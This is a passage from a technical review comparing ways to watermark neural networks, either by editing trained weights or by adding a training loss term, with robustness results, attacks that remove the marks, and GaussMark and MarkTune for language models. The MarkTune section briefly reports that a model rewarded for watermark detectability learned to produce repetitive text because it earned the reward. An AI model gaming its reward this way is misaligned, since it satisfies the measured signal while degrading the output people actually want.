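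Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, measured how long it takes to add a mark to an already trained image classifier. On a single graphics processor, training the unmarked network took an hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The three white-box schemes they tested needed about 9% of the training time on CIFAR-10, or around five minutes. On ImageNet, the slowest scheme of any type, a black-box one, needed a little over 1.6%, or more than an hour and a half.

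For an image classifier, embedding a watermark with a loss term takes minutes or hours, and few owners would edit the trained weights just to save that time. RIGA is the exception because it needs 500 unmarked networks before the owner can mark her first, and training them would take 500 hours at the CIFAR-10 rate. She could presumably reuse them for other marks on the same design, but nobody could train 500 copies of a large language model for this purpose.

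### What the published comparisons leave out

Few studies compare editing trained weights with embedding a watermark through a loss term during training. Bellafqira and Coatrieux divide white-box schemes by how the owner embeds the message, and argue that a loss term allows a principled balance between a strong mark and an accurate model, because the owner can adjust how much the term counts in training. An owner who edits the weights by quantisation index modulation has similar control through the step size. Bellafqira and Coatrieux's accuracy tests can't show which approach works better, because the schemes they compare, DICTION, DeepSigns and ResEncrypt, all embed the mark during training.

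Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) cover more than 190 research contributions in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* and present adding a term to the training loss as the typical way to watermark a model. They criticize earlier experimental comparisons for including only some classical, early methods.

The study by Lukas and colleagues is the most thorough test of robustness. It covers 11 schemes, of which three are white-box: Uchida's scheme, DeepMarks and DeepSigns. All three embed the watermark with a loss term. The researchers ran many removal attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tried several settings for each scheme and attack, then worked out which settings the owner and the attacker would choose if each knew all the results.

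An attack succeeds if the network loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy and the mark falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, Lukas and colleagues tested 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. For Uchida's scheme, the threshold is 58 correct bits out of 100. This low threshold favors the owner, because a mark counts as present even when the message is far too damaged to read.

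No scheme was robust. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove every watermark while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points, except for one black-box scheme, where it was three. No single attack removed all the watermarks, but combinations of attacks did.

The attack on Uchida's scheme, called weight shifting, moves every filter in a layer away from the average filter W̄:

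Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A

Here A is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two changes. If two filters have weights 0.5 and 0.1 at some position, their average is 0.3. With λ₁ = 1 and no noise, the weights become 0.2 and −0.2, and the average is zero. With λ₁ = 2, they become −0.1 and −0.5, and the average is −0.3. Reversing the average at every position in this way would flip every bit of the message. The attacker then fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. Of the attacks that modify the stolen network, this was the only one that removed Uchida's mark.

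Weight shifting works because Uchida's method reads the message from the filter averages. A watermark written to the same averages by editing trained weights would be just as vulnerable, so the attack shows a weakness in Uchida's reading rule rather than in embedding during training. The same is true of DeepSigns, which failed when the attacker randomly reordered the neurons.

Most schemes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point before any attack. DeepMarks lowered it least, and DeepSigns lowered it by more than three points on ImageNet. In Bellafqira and Coatrieux's tests on smaller datasets, DeepSigns had lowered it by between 0.3 and 2 points. A watermark that seems harmless on MNIST or CIFAR-10 may therefore lower accuracy more on a harder task.

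In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models*, Abduljabbar and Younis (2026) sort schemes by whether embedding happens before, during or after training, which differs from the division between editing and training. They place Kuribayashi's cosine-transform scheme under "training", although they note that it modifies weights instead of using a loss function. Their "post-training" group includes fine-tuning and changes to an online service's answers.

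Abduljabbar and Younis's table lists 12 schemes with white-box verification, and only one, TATTOOED, is in the post-training group. It writes its message directly into trained weights and spreads each bit over many of them, as Brown and colleagues' timestamp does. According to the review, TATTOOED survives pruning of up to 99% of the weights but not the physical removal of neurons. Abduljabbar and Younis ran no experiments, so the entries rely on tests by each scheme's own authors.

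### Why the figures don't line up

Experiments in separate papers differ in much more than the embedding method. EmMark, for example, has far more weights per message bit than Uchida's scheme, which may be why it harms the network so little. A fair test would hold fixed the network, the message length and the margin with which each bit is embedded, because a barely readable message is easier to embed than a strong one.

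Researchers also usually reimplement competing schemes themselves, and they have less reason to tune those schemes carefully than their own. This may explain the conflicting overwriting results for DeepSigns.

The attacks also vary in strength. Uchida's watermark survived ordinary fine-tuning but not weight shifting. Edited language models have mostly been tested against milder attacks, so their results can't be ranked against those of Lukas and colleagues.

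### The MPAI tests

MPAI's specification removes some of these differences by testing three methods on the same networks. The first is an edit called No-Constraint Traceability (NCT), which replaces the weights at N secret positions. The second is Uchida's loss term, and the third is a black-box watermark that uses trigger images. The main tests use two image classifiers, VGG16 and the much smaller ResNet8, on CIFAR-10.

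The owner can apply NCT at any point in training, so it can be used to test how much the timing of an edit matters. The table shows the percentage change in ResNet8's classification error relative to an unmarked network.

| Weights replaced | Before training | After 5 epochs | After 50 epochs | After 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| 512 | 6% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| 4,096 | 3% | 8% | 5% | 30% |
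| 16,144 | 1% | 3% | 26% | 175% |

The smaller figures are probably noise. They don't rise steadily with the number of weights, and MPAI reports absolute values, so a 6% improvement looks the same as a 6% deterioration. In the bottom row, replacing 16,144 weights before training made almost no difference, but the same edit after 90 epochs nearly tripled the error. (MPAI's summary gives 192% for this case instead of 175%.) ResNet8's ordinary error seems to be about 20%, judging by how much it grew when heavy pruning reduced the network to guessing. The late edit would therefore have raised it to about 55%.

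This agrees with the explanation for Uchida's result, which is that an edit does little harm if the other weights have time to adjust. The drawback of the early edit is that later training also changes the marked weights. Their correlation with the original mark was only about 0.71, compared with 0.999 for the late edit.

In VGG16, no edit changed the error by more than 14%, and the late edits did no worse than the early ones. The same number of edited weights is a much smaller share of VGG16, which again suggests that tests on small networks overstate the harm of editing.

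At Uchida's setting of λ = 0.01, the loss term changed the error by 2% in VGG16 and 5% in ResNet8. The trigger-based mark, at its standard setting, changed it by 7% in both networks. An early edit and a loss term were about equally harmless to accuracy in these tests. The edit adds nothing to the training time, while the loss term adds about 17% and the triggers about 63%.

However, the two white-box marks serve different purposes. The loss term embeds a message, which MPAI scores by its bit error rate. NCT embeds a list of values, and the verifier only checks whether they still correlate with the original list at a 5% significance level, so one unrelated network in 20 would pass by chance.

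NCT's marked weights may also be easy to find. After MPAI set the smallest 90% of VGG16's weights to zero, the correlation was still at least 0.998. For ordinary weights that follow a bell curve, it would have dropped to about 0.66. The marked weights must be among the largest in the network, where an attacker would look first. MPAI doesn't test whether an outsider can detect the mark, and uses "imperceptibility" to refer only to the network's performance.

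### GaussMark and MarkTune

The closest recent comparison of editing and training concerns language models. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with GaussMark's edit, continues with fine-tuning, and uses the same detector for both methods. Neither method is a white-box watermark, even though the owner writes the mark into the weights, because the verifier examines only text the suspect model has generated, not its weights or activations. Neither carries a multi-bit message.

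GaussMark draws a list of random numbers ξ from a normal distribution and adds it to one weight matrix. This makes some texts slightly more likely and others less. To test a text y, the verifier uses the original, unmarked model to calculate the gradient g, which shows how the log-probability of y would respond to a small change in each weight of that matrix. She then computes

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

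where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For text that has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. If ξ is (0.4, 0.3), g is (3, 4) and σ is 0.2, then ψ is 2.4/(0.2 · 5) = 2.4, and the text just passes.

Zhao and colleagues searched for a suitable matrix in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, and added noise about as large as the matrix's own weights, yet perplexity rose by only 5%. Uchida's edit of a small classifier was far less successful, which is one more sign that results from a small classifier don't carry over to large models.

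MarkTune starts with noise about 60% to 70% as strong as GaussMark's. The model then generates texts, and reinforcement learning rewards those with a high ψ. A second term in the objective preserves quality by training the model to predict text written by people. As a control, Zhao and colleagues applied the same training to the original model without adding noise first. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on 500 news texts of 200 tokens each, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

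| Method | Marked texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | 4.92 |
| Edit alone (GaussMark) | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| Training alone, weak quality term | 95.2% | 6.21 |
| Training alone, strong quality term | 81.2% | 5.01 |
| Weaker edit, then training (MarkTune) | 96.4% | 5.04 |

With the strong quality term, training alone had slightly better perplexity than the edit alone and detected only 12 more texts, which could be chance. With the weak quality term, it detected many more, but the model had learned to produce repetitive text because that earned the reward. Combining training with the edit worked clearly better than either method alone. On Llama 2 7B, the combination raised detection from 71.2% to 98.2%, at almost the same perplexity as the edit.

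The combination also made the watermark more resistant to further fine-tuning. After an attacker fine-tuned the model for 1,500 more steps, the verifier still detected 73.0% of MarkTune's texts, compared with 49.6% and 38.4% for the two versions without the edit.

Zhao and colleagues used the same model, texts and detector for both methods, so differences in message length or implementation can't explain these results. But MarkTune's extra training also exposes the model to more human writing, which could improve its perplexity even without a watermark. When they replaced the training on human writing with a penalty for moving away from the original model, MarkTune no longer beat GaussMark at the same quality. Its advantage therefore depends on the training target, and an owner without suitable text or a stronger model to imitate might not get it.

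It also takes much more computation. Training took about eight hours for Qwen3-4B and 13.5 hours for Llama 2 7B on four H200 data-centre processors. Because the reward depends on the key, the owner would have to repeat the training for every customer who needs a different key. For 1,000 customers, this would take 11 months on the same four processors with the smaller model, whereas GaussMark needs only a new set of random numbers for each copy.
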